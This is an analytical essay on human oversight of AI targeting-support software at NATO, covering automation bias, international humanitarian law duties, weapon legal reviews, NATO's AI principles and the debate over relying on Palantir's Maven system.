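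Wood is right that control can exist without a person at the last step, at least for short periods and within narrow limits. In a headquarters with decision support, the commander may need to give more attention to the noon meeting about the rules than to the click at night, though the click is not necessarily worthless. Wood contrasts will-extending systems with "will-offloading" ones, and an officer who approves whatever the system recommends, with no view of her own, seems closer to offloading her will than extending it, even though she is in the loop.

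### Control or command?

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command". It argues that "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, which would waste the military advantages of AI. Its model is mission command, in which a leader states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, then trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve it. NATO already uses mission command as its general philosophy for commanding people.

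This would suit a busy headquarters. A commander who approves every step becomes a bottleneck, and officers learned long ago to delegate. But mission command works because subordinates understand what the commander wants. A planner told to stop the column without leaving a gap might suggest blocking the bridge, which a program built to rank brigades would not do. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

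A commander can treat software as a subordinate only to the extent that she knows what it will do with her instructions. The conditions about understanding and predicting the system therefore still apply, whichever term people prefer.

### Many hands

If control is divided among many people at many moments, each of them can hold someone else responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. After a wrongful strike, the night officer may truthfully say that she had a minute to decide and no picture. The engineer may say, just as truthfully, that the threshold met the specification, the intelligence cell that it passed on the record it was given, and the commander that she relied on her staff.

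Spreading control can also weaken the checks. If five people review each target and each independently catches half of the mistakes, only about 3% get through. If each relies on the other four and catches one mistake in ten, 59% get through. That is more than the 50% that would get past a single reviewer who knows nobody else will look and catches half.

Van Diggelen and colleagues reply that armed forces have dealt with the problem of many hands for centuries and have ways of assigning responsibility, though AI requires them to develop these further. Boardman and McNeish recommend clear lines of accountability for the effects of AI systems, and the human oversight framework they describe includes a record of who is responsible for what. In a headquarters, the log for each target could list who last checked the target's record, who set the threshold and who approved the strike.

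Recording names alone could create more crumple zones. The tracing condition helps because it requires somebody who understood the system, and the six conditions help decide how much each person can fairly answer for. If the night officer had a sharp image and three minutes to review it, she should answer for approving a crane lorry as a target. If she had one line of text and sixty targets an hour, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set up her shift that way.

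## What law and NATO policy require of the person who decides

A commander at Brunssum has the same legal duties whether a colleague or a program proposed the target. These duties come from international humanitarian law, which limits how armed forces may fight. Much of that law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarises the three duties that matter most here. Under distinction, the person who decides may attack only fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Under proportionality, she may not attack even a lawful target if the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage she expects. Under precautions, she must take all feasible steps to spare civilians.

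Software can help with part of the proportionality decision. Suppose a program estimates that a strike on a missile launcher would kill two people in the house next door. The headquarters can compare such forecasts with what happened after earlier strikes, but whether two deaths are excessive for one launcher is a matter of judgement, because deaths and launchers have no common unit. If the screen displays only "proportionate", somebody has already decided how many deaths a launcher justifies, and a commander who accepts the label accepts that judgement without knowing what it was.

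Article 57 of the Protocol, which Queguiner goes through item by item, contains the duty to verify targets. The duty applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", not only to the officer who presses "approve". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes clear that it is not. If they doubt whether a school or a house is in military use, under Article 52 they must presume that it is not.

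Thirty of NATO's 32 members are parties to the Protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Türkiye did neither. The three duties still apply to both countries as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, although the United States disputes some of the details.

### The reasonable commander

"Feasible" means practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Britain and several other Allies said so when they ratified the Protocol. They added that commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a court should not judge them with hindsight.

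Lawyers call this the standard of the reasonable commander. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave the best-known version in its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić, which asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under this standard, a commander is excused for an honest mistake, but not for failing to know something she could easily have found out.

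Commanders have always relied on other people's work, and the law allows it. In 2000 a committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor reviewed NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and recommended against pursuing senior leaders, because another agency had given them wrong information. But it also wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on targets. Relying on a recommendation can therefore be reasonable if the commander has good grounds to think that the system behind it works, whether that system consists of analysts, software or both.

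In this invented case, relying on software would meet the standard. The forty vehicles have crossed the Baltic border and fighting has begun. The software flags a missile launcher in a field and recommends an artillery strike. The launcher has just fired and will probably drive away within ten minutes. The screen shows a drone picture taken four minutes ago and a radar track. The two detectors that flagged the vehicle use different sources, and the headquarters tested both on similar terrain last month. An analyst sees launch tubes in the picture, and there are no houses within a kilometre. The commander approves the strike after three minutes.

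If the "launcher" turns out to be a lorry with pipes on the back and the driver dies, the commander has made a terrible mistake but has probably not broken the law. She used the checks she had time for and had reason to believe they worked.

In the second case, the same software recommends striking a building labelled "barracks", and the commander has until the next morning to decide. With one click she could see that the record is eleven years old, and she could check a public map in a minute. Instead, she approves the strike after 20 seconds because it is second on the list. She has not done everything feasible to verify the target. In principle, that would be true even if the building were still a barracks, though her failure would probably go unchallenged. If the building is now a school, she cannot use the software's recommendation as a defence.

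### When the headquarters sets the pace

The night officer with sixty recommendations an hour and one line of text is a harder case. She might be right that she did everything feasible in 60 seconds, but her headquarters chose the pace. The shortage of time is a real military circumstance when a launcher is about to drive off, but when the target is a building, it results from the staffing plan. The people who wrote that plan are also among those who "plan" the attack, and the more convincing reading of Article 57 is that they must slow the work down or add officers until somebody can verify each target.

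Better software can also raise the standard. If a program can in a second check every proposed target against a list of schools, a headquarters will find it hard to argue that the check wasn't feasible. Alerts about old records, like those that commanders reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike, have the same effect. A commander who might otherwise not have known that a record was old has to explain why she ignored the warning.

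No treaty specifies how certain, as a percentage, a commander must be before striking. A single flag from the launcher detector described earlier was right only 32% of the time, and two independent flags were right 96% of the time. Few people would call it reasonable to strike on a single flag with no further check. Striking becomes reasonable at some point between those figures, and that point probably depends on who might die if the flag is wrong and how dangerous the launcher is if it's right.

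In her Lieber Institute article, Greipl objects more fundamentally that the law assumes an idealised decision-maker who reasons without emotion or bias and stays in control of the tools. Real officers tend to trust machines too readily under pressure, and she doubts that safeguards such as extra time will be enough. Automation bias is a problem for a standard based on what a reasonable person would do, because reasonable people have it. But researchers have documented it since the 1990s, so a reasonable commander should know about it and organise checks accordingly. A commander who gives one officer sixty recommendations an hour to review can hardly claim that the officer's failure to keep checking them was unforeseeable.

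### Does software that advises need a legal review?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The duty starts when the state studies, develops or buys the item.

Lawyers disagree on whether the Article 36 legal review covers software that only gives advice. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that some of this software is a "means" of warfare. Under the definition Buchan adopts, a means is equipment that isn't itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force using it. Software would qualify if it processes information used in targeting. Israel's Lavender would therefore need a review even though people made the final decisions, but a program that helps a ship navigate would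 not.

The United States takes a narrower approach and reviews only weapons and weapon systems. An old US Army definition limits a weapon system to the weapon and the components that directly cause injury or damage. Other states include a sensor or program that is integral to the weapon. Buchan gives the example of Israel's Iron Dome, an air defence system that identifies rockets and shoots them down in one continuous process. MSS NATO passes a list to an officer, who may or may not act on it, so it probably falls outside even the broader definition.

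One argument for drawing the line narrowly is practical. Almost everything in a headquarters contributes to targeting in some way, including weather forecasts and spreadsheets. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but fewer than 20 are known to review new weapons. If the duty covered every program, states might produce thousands of worthless reviews.

Still, Buchan's reading fits the purpose of Article 36 better, because a program that labels a school as a barracks can cause an unlawful strike just as a faulty missile can. The worry about spreadsheets mostly disappears if lawyers review individual functions rather than whole products. In MSS NATO, the function that compares the fuel needs of twelve brigades would need no review, but the ones that flag launchers and rank targets would. Goussac and Liivoja recommend something similar in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series*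 (2025). They would ask what the software does and which legal rules apply to that function, and spend little time on whether it counts as a "means".

### What a review could find

A legal review would rarely find decision support software unlawful in all circumstances, so its value would be in the conditions it sets. Buchan explains that reviewers who can't get good enough assurances from the engineers may limit a system to defence, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to use under direct human control. For the launcher detector, a reviewer could allow its use on open ground in summer but require a second source in snow.

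Good test results are not always enough for this. Buchan points out that a system may distinguish fighters from civilians very well in tests without anyone knowing why, in which case its success may be "more luck than judgement". Opponents can also deceive the system. For example, they might change a school bus's appearance so that the software mistakes it for a military transport, and tests on ordinary buses would not reveal that weakness.

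Software also changes after the review. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, while British policy since 2016 has been to review a system again after "any change" in its use or capability. Australia wants reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their service life. Taken literally, the British rule would require frequent reviews in a headquarters where staff build their own applications, sometimes overnight. Under Buchan's rule, somebody has to decide which changes are material. Retraining a detector on pictures of snow surely is, since it changes which vehicles the detector flags. Changing the colour of the symbols might also be material if the old colours showed how reliable each record was.

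Reviewers also need information that the supplier may hold. Goussac and Liivoja write that companies often have extensive data on how their systems perform, but that contracts and trade secrets can keep it from the state. They compare buying AI to buying a service, because the supplier keeps updating it after the sale. A one-off review at purchase is poorly suited to such systems.

MSS NATO raises a further difficulty because NATO bought it but is not a party to the Protocol. Each of the thirty Allies that are parties would have to decide whether it has "adopted" the software when its officers use it. Neither NATO nor any of these Allies seems to have published a legal review of the software, but one may exist, since states usually keep their reviews secret.

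### NATO's six principles

NATO's first AI strategy, adopted in October 2021, commits the Allies to six Principles of Responsible Use. The principles apply to every kind of AI, including decision support. The wording of the first three comes from Security Affairs, and the wording of the others comes from NATO. The last column of the table gives one thing an inspector could check in the night officer's headquarters.

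| Principle | What the Allies promise | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | AI use will follow national and international law | Has a lawyer reviewed the functions used for targeting? |
| Responsibility and accountability | People will use appropriate judgement and care, with "clear human responsibility" | Does the log name whoever last checked the record, as well as whoever approved the strike? |
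| Explainability and traceability | AI will be appropriately understandable and transparent | Can the officer open the picture behind the symbol? |
| Reliability | Tests will cover each intended use throughout the system's life | Does anyone know the detector's error rate in snow? |
| Governability | People will interact with AI appropriately and be able to switch it off | Who can turn off a failing detector, and how fast? |
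| Bias mitigation | Developers and users will minimise unintended bias in AI and its data | Do the training pictures include civilian lorries from the region? |

The principle of lawfulness adds no new duty, because the law already binds the Allies. The other five principles are political commitments that no court enforces. They are also vague. Three of the six depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", so the night officer's headquarters could claim to meet them because her name in the log identifies a human responsible for the strike and her "reject" button is a form of human-machine interaction.

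None of NATO's six principles for responsible use of AI mentions automation bias. People usually understand bias mitigation to be about skewed data or results, but the text refers to bias in the "use of AI applications", so NATO could read it to cover officers who approve too readily. The problem fits more naturally under governability, because an officer who never rejects a recommendation is not interacting appropriately with the machine.

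The principles need numbers and tests before they can be used to check MSS NATO. According to Nguyen (2024), in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, this is the job of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which NATO set up in 2022. NATO describes the board as a forum for the Allies and the focal point for NATO's work on responsible AI. That description does not include the power to stop a headquarters from using a system.

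In February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard for AI, due by the end of that year. The standard was meant to turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", including quality controls (NATO, 2023). NATO does not seem to have published a finished version. Its revised strategy of July 2024 kept the six principles and listed intended results, including a better-trained workforce and "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" and other tools. This suggests that much of the system for checking AI was still being developed a few months before NATO began writing the requirement for MSS NATO.

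NATO does not seem to have revised the strategy again in 2026, but it could make the principles much firmer without a revision. SACEUR could order that every target shown to an officer include a link to its source, or NCIA could set maximum error rates in a contract. If either has done so, it is not public.

### The American directive and what it leaves out

The best-known national rule on military autonomy is US Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. The U.S. Department of Defense explained at the time that the directive aims to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. It requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. Lawfare points out that it doesn't ban any kind of autonomous weapon, although many people think it does.

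That review has been a weak safeguard so far. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that officials can waive it "in cases of urgent military need", and that as of 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through it.

The directive covers weapons, not decision support. If an American officer fires a guided missile at a crane lorry because software labelled it a launcher, the directive applies to how the missile's own functions work but not to the label. It therefore offers very little protection to a headquarters officer who works mostly with labels and rankings.

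It may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. By early December there was no public sign of the new version. European Allies have an interest in its content because American forces operate from their territory. In a letter about the update, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon what protects civilians in host nations from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

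The Pentagon approved a new version of American targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg saw the text, and NDTV republished its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine covers AI recommendations and describes today's systems as having a human in the loop. It also describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop, and says that completely autonomous systems may become necessary. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

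The same document warns the armed forces against depending too much on AI results without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the report. The document is one of the few official texts on targeting that address automation bias. The doctrine says AI-enhanced decisions need clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

The Pentagon also has general principles for AI, much like NATO's. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after its release (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always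 followed, report shows* (2026)). The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Even so, NATO has published less than this about its own principles. According to the audit's director, the people who build these tools knew that the principles mattered, but the Pentagon had set them out in a memo rather than a formal instruction. NATO's principles have no greater formal authority.

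### Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands

Britain's rules cover more decision-support software than the American directive does. JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, applies to AI throughout defence, including software that only advises. As a party to Additional Protocol I, Britain is also legally required to review new weapons and means of warfare, which the United States does as a matter of policy.

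Continental Allies have the same duty but describe it differently. Buchan quotes Denmark's military manual, which requires a review of "all weapons, weapons systems and delivery systems". Software that proposes targets is none of these, so a Danish lawyer who relied only on the manual could exclude it from review, although Article 36 also mentions means of warfare. The Netherlands, in a joint paper with Switzerland, includes a targeting sensor if it is a critical part of a missile system. By that rule, a camera inside the missile needs a review, but a detector at headquarters that finds the target an hour earlier might not, even though an error in either could send the missile to the wrong place.

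France has proposed that states share information on how they carry out reviews and agree on best practices. That would help at Brunssum, where officers from all these countries may sit in front of the same screen.

### What governments have agreed about automation bias

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. The declaration calls on these states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. It also calls for legal reviews.

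The Declaration covers military AI in general, not just weapons, so it applies to the commander with her ranked list of brigades. But it is not legally binding, and its remedy for automation bias is training. In the experiments on cadets and civilians, knowing more about AI did not clearly protect people from bad advice.

The UN talks could in theory lead to binding rules, but they concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states can each block a decision. In March 2026 the draft text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over such weapons, according to ThePrint. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that some participants had already complained about the absence of earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The expert group adopted its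 final report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations, 2026).

The United States and Russia had several safeguards removed in the last stage of the negotiations, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing *The Washington Post*. One would have required a person to verify a target selected by AI before a strike, and others would have required systems to work predictably and reliably. Neither UNN nor ThePrint mentions a clause on automation bias.

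Article 57 already requires most NATO members to do everything feasible to verify a target, so losing the verification clause matters less for them than it might seem. A clause that demanded only a human check might not have helped much, because the night officer checks every target in the sense that she looks at a line of text and presses a button. To deal with automation bias, the clause would have had to state what the person must be able to see and how much time she must have.

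The treaty's members agreed at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They left open whether it will be binding. Nearly 100 countries had wanted a binding treaty soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed committing to one, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

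The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Both reactions are fair, because after more than ten years of discussion, states have agreed to write something down, but a single government can still keep it from becoming law.

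Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover MSS NATO as its makers and users describe it today, because a person has to act on its suggestions. Such a treaty could apply if NATO connected the software to weapons and let strikes go ahead unless an officer stopped them, because the officer at Brunssum would then be supervising an autonomous weapon.

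## Human control when thirty-two nations share one system

A target on the screen at Brunssum may be based on intelligence from several countries, each of which keeps some secrets from the others. In a hypothetical case, nation A supplies a satellite picture of a walled compound with eight lorries in it, slightly blurred to hide how good its satellite is. Nation B intercepts radio traffic from an enemy command post. To protect its source, B shares only a summary, with the position rounded to the nearest ten kilometres. MSS NATO matches the two records and draws one symbol, "command post". An officer of nation C approves a strike, and two aircraft of nation D bomb the compound.

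The command post was four kilometres away, and the lorries were ambulances. The mistake arose when the software treated a rounded position as exact, although neither nation had supplied false information.

| | What it could have known | How it could have stopped the strike | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation A | Its sharp original shows red crosses on the roofs | By warning NATO, if it had known that the compound was a target | Helping an unlawful strike, but only if it knew the circumstances |
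| Nation B | The position was rounded | The same way as A | The same as A |
| The company | How its program treats rounded positions | By changing the program or warning its users beforehand | Mainly its contract and national law |
| Nation C | The symbol rested on only two records, if the screen listed them | By rejecting the target or questioning A and B | Its officer's decision |
| Nation D | Whatever its staff and aircrew could see for themselves | By refusing the mission or breaking off the attack | The attack |

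A and B knew the most, but nobody had told them that their records were about to support a strike. C's officer had the power to stop it, but she could not have seen the red crosses even if she had opened the picture. She could have asked A for a sharper picture, but that might have taken hours.

D had the last chance to stop the mission. In coalition operations, a nation usually keeps a "red card", a veto that its representative can use if a mission breaks national rules. But a representative who checks the target on MSS NATO sees the same symbol as C's officer. Only the aircrew have an independent view, through the aircraft's camera, perhaps for a minute and in the dark.

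### Who answers for the strike

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, so D is responsible for its aircrew's actions and C for its officer's. NATO may also be responsible, because under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2011, an international organisation is responsible for what forces lent to it do when it has effective control over those actions. A NATO headquarters directed this strike, but the nations kept full command of their people, and lawyers disagree about how much each fact should count.

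The Commission's 2001 articles on states matter more for A and B. Under them, a state that helps another break the law shares responsibility if it knew the circumstances. A nation that sends a truthful picture and learns nothing further is unlikely to be responsible under this rule. If A's analysts had seen the red crosses, learned of the planned strike and kept supplying pictures for it, the case against A would be much stronger. Neither set of articles is a treaty, but courts treat much of the 2001 set as existing law.

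If each person acted reasonably on the information they had, there may also be no breach of the law for any state to answer for, even though the bombs hit ambulances. Dividing the work among nations makes this more likely because it also divides the knowledge. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* similarly questions whether the way coalitions have made joint decisions so far suits operations in which one nation's AI passes its output to another nation's operators.

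A real strike in Afghanistan that involved no AI had the same split between approval and execution. On 4 September 2009 a German colonel serving with NATO's force in Kunduz ordered two American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized. He relied on an informant who said only insurgents were there. The American crews suggested flying low first to scatter the crowd, and he declined. Dozens of people died, many of them civilians. German prosecutors dropped the case against him in 2010 because he had believed no civilians were present, and Germany paid the families without accepting legal liability. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had investigated adequately. The legal consequences were slight and fell mostly on Germany, whose officer had given the order.

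### Caveats on forces and on data

National caveats on forces are much older than AI decision support. During the war in Afghanistan, Germany's parliament largely confined German troops to Kabul and the north. Coalition staffs have tracked such limits in "enormous spreadsheets", according to CSET's *Coalition Operations*, a study from September 2026. A program that reads the spreadsheet could stop recommending units whose caveats bar them from a mission. It would still have trouble with a caveat that includes the words "except in an emergency", because a government has to decide whether an emergency exists.

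MSS NATO can enforce caveats on data more strictly than the older method, under which a nation had to rely on every officer remembering not to forward an email. The task force puts a "not for targeting" tag in a picture's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it, to keep the picture off the targeting screens. Lubecke, the task force's AI chief, told SIGNAL Media that encryption binds such rules to each piece of data as it moves between the targeting, intelligence and operations-centre systems. The NATO staff who own the data set the rules.

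This prevents a common kind of mistake, and it may persuade nations to share pictures they would otherwise withhold, though nobody seems to have published evidence that it does. Lubecke said that "you can't even make the mistake anymore", which is true for the officer at the targeting screen. But whoever enters the picture can still forget the tag or choose the wrong one, and the software will then apply the wrong rule every time.

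The tag also hides evidence against a strike. Suppose A had bought a sharp commercial picture that shows the red crosses, and the seller forbade its use for targeting. An intelligence officer at Brunssum can see the picture, but the officer who checks the target can't, and she has no reason to ask for it because she doesn't know it exists. The law requires doing everything feasible to verify a target. The officer could more easily argue that looking at the picture wasn't feasible for her, but the headquarters would struggle to argue this because it had the picture on its own servers.

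Much of this danger would be removed by a rule that lets a restricted picture count against striking a target but never in favor of it. Some nations might object that this still uses their picture for targeting, and even a note saying "restricted record exists" reveals something. NATO does not seem to have said whether its system offers either option.

Data fusion adds a further problem, because one symbol can combine restricted and unrestricted records. Suppose a symbol combines five records, each with an independent 20% chance of being tagged as restricted. If one tagged record is enough to remove the symbol from the targeting screen, only about 33% of such symbols (0.8^5) remain. If a symbol with a tagged record stays, restricted data helps determine the target, and the nation that supplied the data may never find out. The software could recalculate the symbol without the tagged record,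 but then the officer who assessed the threat and the officer who approves the strike may see different descriptions of the same compound.

### One error in every headquarters

According to Forsal, Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, told *The Times* that in a war with Russia the Alliance would build its whole common picture and choose its targets on this system. A rule that treats rounded positions as exact would then cause the same mistake in Brunssum, Naples and Norfolk. If officers in the three headquarters compared results, they would find that they agreed and would probably feel reassured.

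Suppose the shared system mislabels 2% of objects, while three separate systems would each mislabel 6% and make their mistakes independently. The figures for 1,000 objects that all three headquarters look at would be:

| | One shared system | Three separate systems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in each headquarters | 20 | 60 |
| Objects that all three get wrong | 20 | about 0.2 |
| Objects on which they disagree | 0 | about 169 |

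The shared system is three times as accurate as the separate systems, but its mistakes cause no disagreement. With separate systems, nearly every mistake causes a disagreement, which leaves people with 169 disputes to settle.

An opponent could exploit a shared system too, because a decoy that fools the detector in one place will fool it everywhere the system is used. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) warns that adversaries could use AI to interfere with command and to spread false information that turns allies against each other. Vice Admiral Morley, the deputy commander at Norfolk, told Rozouvan that NATO needed to be careful about how it puts data into the system and takes it out.

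Separate systems also cause errors, often simpler ones, because a headquarters may decide without seeing a record that somebody else already has. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado could not see the wider air picture, and the analyst's note about the Minab site was in a system not connected to the targeting database. *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight*, published by the Australian think tank ASPI, describes how different procedures, standards and caveats slow every coalition, and expresses the hope that AI can connect them.

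The disagreements in the table are also useful only if the three headquarters can compare their results, which requires a connection between them. The reply is therefore right about sharing data, but it doesn't justify using one program for all the analysis. NATO would probably do best to share its records widely while some nations analyse them with different software. This would cost more, and it wouldn't protect against errors in the shared records.

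### What holds coalitions back

The CSET study by Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn examines four ways decision support could help armed forces fight together: building a common picture, supporting decisions on targets, translating, and speeding up foreign disclosure, a country's process for deciding whether to share secrets with an ally. The researchers use the American Maven Smart System as their main example and find advantages in all four. Language barriers, for example, have contributed to near-fatal incidents in the field.

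They conclude that the main obstacles are political or bureaucratic. Governments restrict what they share, follow different technical and security standards, and don't fully trust their partners or the technology. Newer worries include public anger at American suppliers and the US government's recent actions against the AI company Anthropic, which have made American firms look less reliable as partners.

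NATO's experience supports the point about bureaucracy. Security accreditation can take 18 months on American networks, but MSS NATO received its first approval after six months and full approval after a year. The technical work was presumably no easier in Mons, so much of the usual delay must have other causes.

The finding is about what stops armed forces from adopting the software and does not establish that coalition commanders decide better with it. The four uses also carry risks. A disclosure officer who gets 200 proposals a day to release documents can over-rely on them, as a night officer can with targets, and nobody can take back a secret once an ally has read it. The line between political and technical obstacles is also less clear than it sounds. Marking a picture "not for targeting" is a political decision, but once the software has merged that picture with four other records,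 somebody has to work out technically what the decision covers.

### The argument about Palantir

Some European critics fear that the US government could switch off MSS NATO. Others worry more about who can see the data, or about relying on one foreign company for decades.

The first fear grew in October 2026, when Ukraine reported that its military Starlink terminals had stopped working on fast-moving platforms. US and Ukrainian officials gave conflicting explanations, but European officials suspected a political motive because President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries. Mosley responded that Palantir's software had "no kill switches" and that neither the company nor the US government could turn it off (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*). Colonel David, the director of Task Force Maven, had already told SIGNAL Media that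 NATO owns all its data, runs the system on its own servers in its own data centre and controls every update.

The comparison with Starlink is weaker than it looks, because a satellite operator can cut off a terminal from its own network, while NATO's copy of Maven runs on machines that NATO controls. Mosley's assurance is therefore plausible. NATO can decide which updates to install, but it would still need somebody to write them. If Washington barred Palantir from helping, the system at SHAPE would keep running but slowly get worse as data formats changed and faults went unrepaired. NATO does not seem to have published any contract terms for that case.

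In April 2026, the head of Germany's cyber command, Thomas Daum, ruled out buying Maven, calling it "inconceivable" for a private company's staff to have access to the national military database. In October, Mosley told Gray that customers decide whether Palantir's employees take part, and that any who do hold a security clearance and are citizens of the country concerned. The army of Switzerland, which is not in NATO, turned Palantir down partly because it feared that the US government could use the software as a "back door", according to Digi24's *Palantir susține că poate salva Europa*, a Romanian account of an article in *The Times*.

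Discussing Ukraine, Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London argued that a company can benefit from data it processes without owning or keeping it (IBTimes UK's *Palantir News*). Palantir replied that it never uses customers' data for its own purposes.

The strongest argument for Maven is that it is already available. SACEUR, General Grynkewich, said this summer that he had found nothing else that could combine such varied data so flexibly. Admiral Pierre Vandier, head of Allied Command Transformation, said that Europe had no viable alternative for now (The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*). Both men lead organisations already committed to the system, but some European officials agree that nothing yet matches its scale and experience.

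NATO has also tried to make the platform less American. David told AFCEA in June that ten prototypes from across Europe, selected from 425 applications, were about to be added to it. The additions give NATO a choice of tools, though all of them still run on Palantir's platform.

### Where the alternatives stand

France is developing Arcadia, a command system that uses AI to combine battlefield data. Its army has tested the system in France and Romania, according to Euronews (2026). Euronews quotes General Patrick Justel, the army's deputy chief of staff, as saying European partners tell France they chose Maven because they had no alternative. As of mid-November, the French procurement agency planned to award at least some contracts by the end of the year and have a version ready for the field by mid-2027 (Reuters' *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*).

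In July, President Macron and Chancellor Merz agreed to examine a "European sovereign digital backbone", starting from Arcadia and "comparable German solutions" (TNW's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*). In internal notes described in TNW's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*, German officials object that Arcadia's technology comes only from French defence suppliers, including Mistral AI, Thales and Airbus, so Germany would exchange one dependence for another. The European Commission also declined to treat Arcadia as a common European project, though France can apply again.

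**Germany** has ruled out Palantir for its armed forces and wants to start using its own data platform in 2027. A person familiar with the plans told Reuters that the shortlisted systems would not match Palantir's but should meet about 80% of the army's needs within a year. Mosley still hopes to change the government's mind.

**The Netherlands** has used Palantir's software on a small scale since 2010 (Euronews (2026)). Derk Boswijk, the state secretary for defence, set out the country's plans in the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 29 June. The ministry will build a European system, expects a basic version to be working by mid-2028, and will keep using Palantir until then. In the meantime, the data stays in the Netherlands, and only Dutch Palantir employees with a security clearance may enter the network. They see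 only metadata, such as where data came from and how often people use it. Limiting them to metadata is sensible, although usage figures alone can reveal what a headquarters is interested in.

Some members of parliament want more. The motion *Motie van het lid Dassen* (Dassen, 2026) proposed ending all use of Palantir within two years and mentioned MSS in NATO. Boswijk's plan only begins the phase-out at about that point, and the Dutch government can't remove NATO's software from Brunssum by itself, although the headquarters is on Dutch soil. In October another motion, *Motie van het lid Jagtenberg c.s. over een concrete tijdlijn* (Jagtenberg, 2026), asked for a concrete timeline. On 27 October, in *Het FTM-artikel 'Palantir heeft ‘gevaarlijke’ grip op cruciale Europese infrastructuur'*, Dassen (2026) asked whether the ministry had been running a pilot for some time to examine buying Maven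 and, if so, why it had not told parliament.

A European system would address the fear of dependence but would not reduce automation bias. An officer can wrongly approve a crane lorry as a missile launcher as easily on a French system as on an American one. Comparing the outputs of several national systems might reveal errors in any one of them, provided the systems can exchange data. Germany's army chief, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, has said that whether they can is an open question.

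The German brigade in Lithuania may be the first to have to exchange data between its own software and MSS NATO. Helsing, a German company, says it could give the brigade an early version of its new Clarity software within months, while Brunssum would keep using MSS NATO. The two systems would have to handle positions, times, symbols and caveats the same way. If Brunssum sends the brigade a picture marked "not for targeting" and the brigade's software doesn't recognise the tag, the picture could appear on the brigade's targeting screen.

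## Measures against over-reliance and the evidence for them

In an invented war in December 2026, MSS NATO recommends a building as a target, and an officer at Brunssum has to approve or reject it. An analyst recorded the building as a barracks in December 2018 after studying satellite pictures. The army moved out in 2022, and the town turned the building into a clinic. From above it has hardly changed, apart from a new gate and a car park. Public maps show the clinic, but nobody has updated the analyst's record.

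If she approves it, she makes an error of commission. An earlier error of omission may have led to it, if she never looked the building up because no alert prompted her to.

| Measure | Error it mainly addresses | Would it expose the clinic before the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | Commission | Only if she looks at more than the old record |
| Source and date | Both | Yes, if she sees the right date and acts on it |
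| Confidence score | Commission | No, unless the score falls as the record ages |
| Explanation | Algorithm aversion | Only if it mentions the record's age |
| Second reviewer | Both | Only if the reviewer uses another source |
| Planted errors | Both | Not directly, but they show whether officers miss such records |
| Limit on approvals | Both | Only if she has something to check in the extra time |
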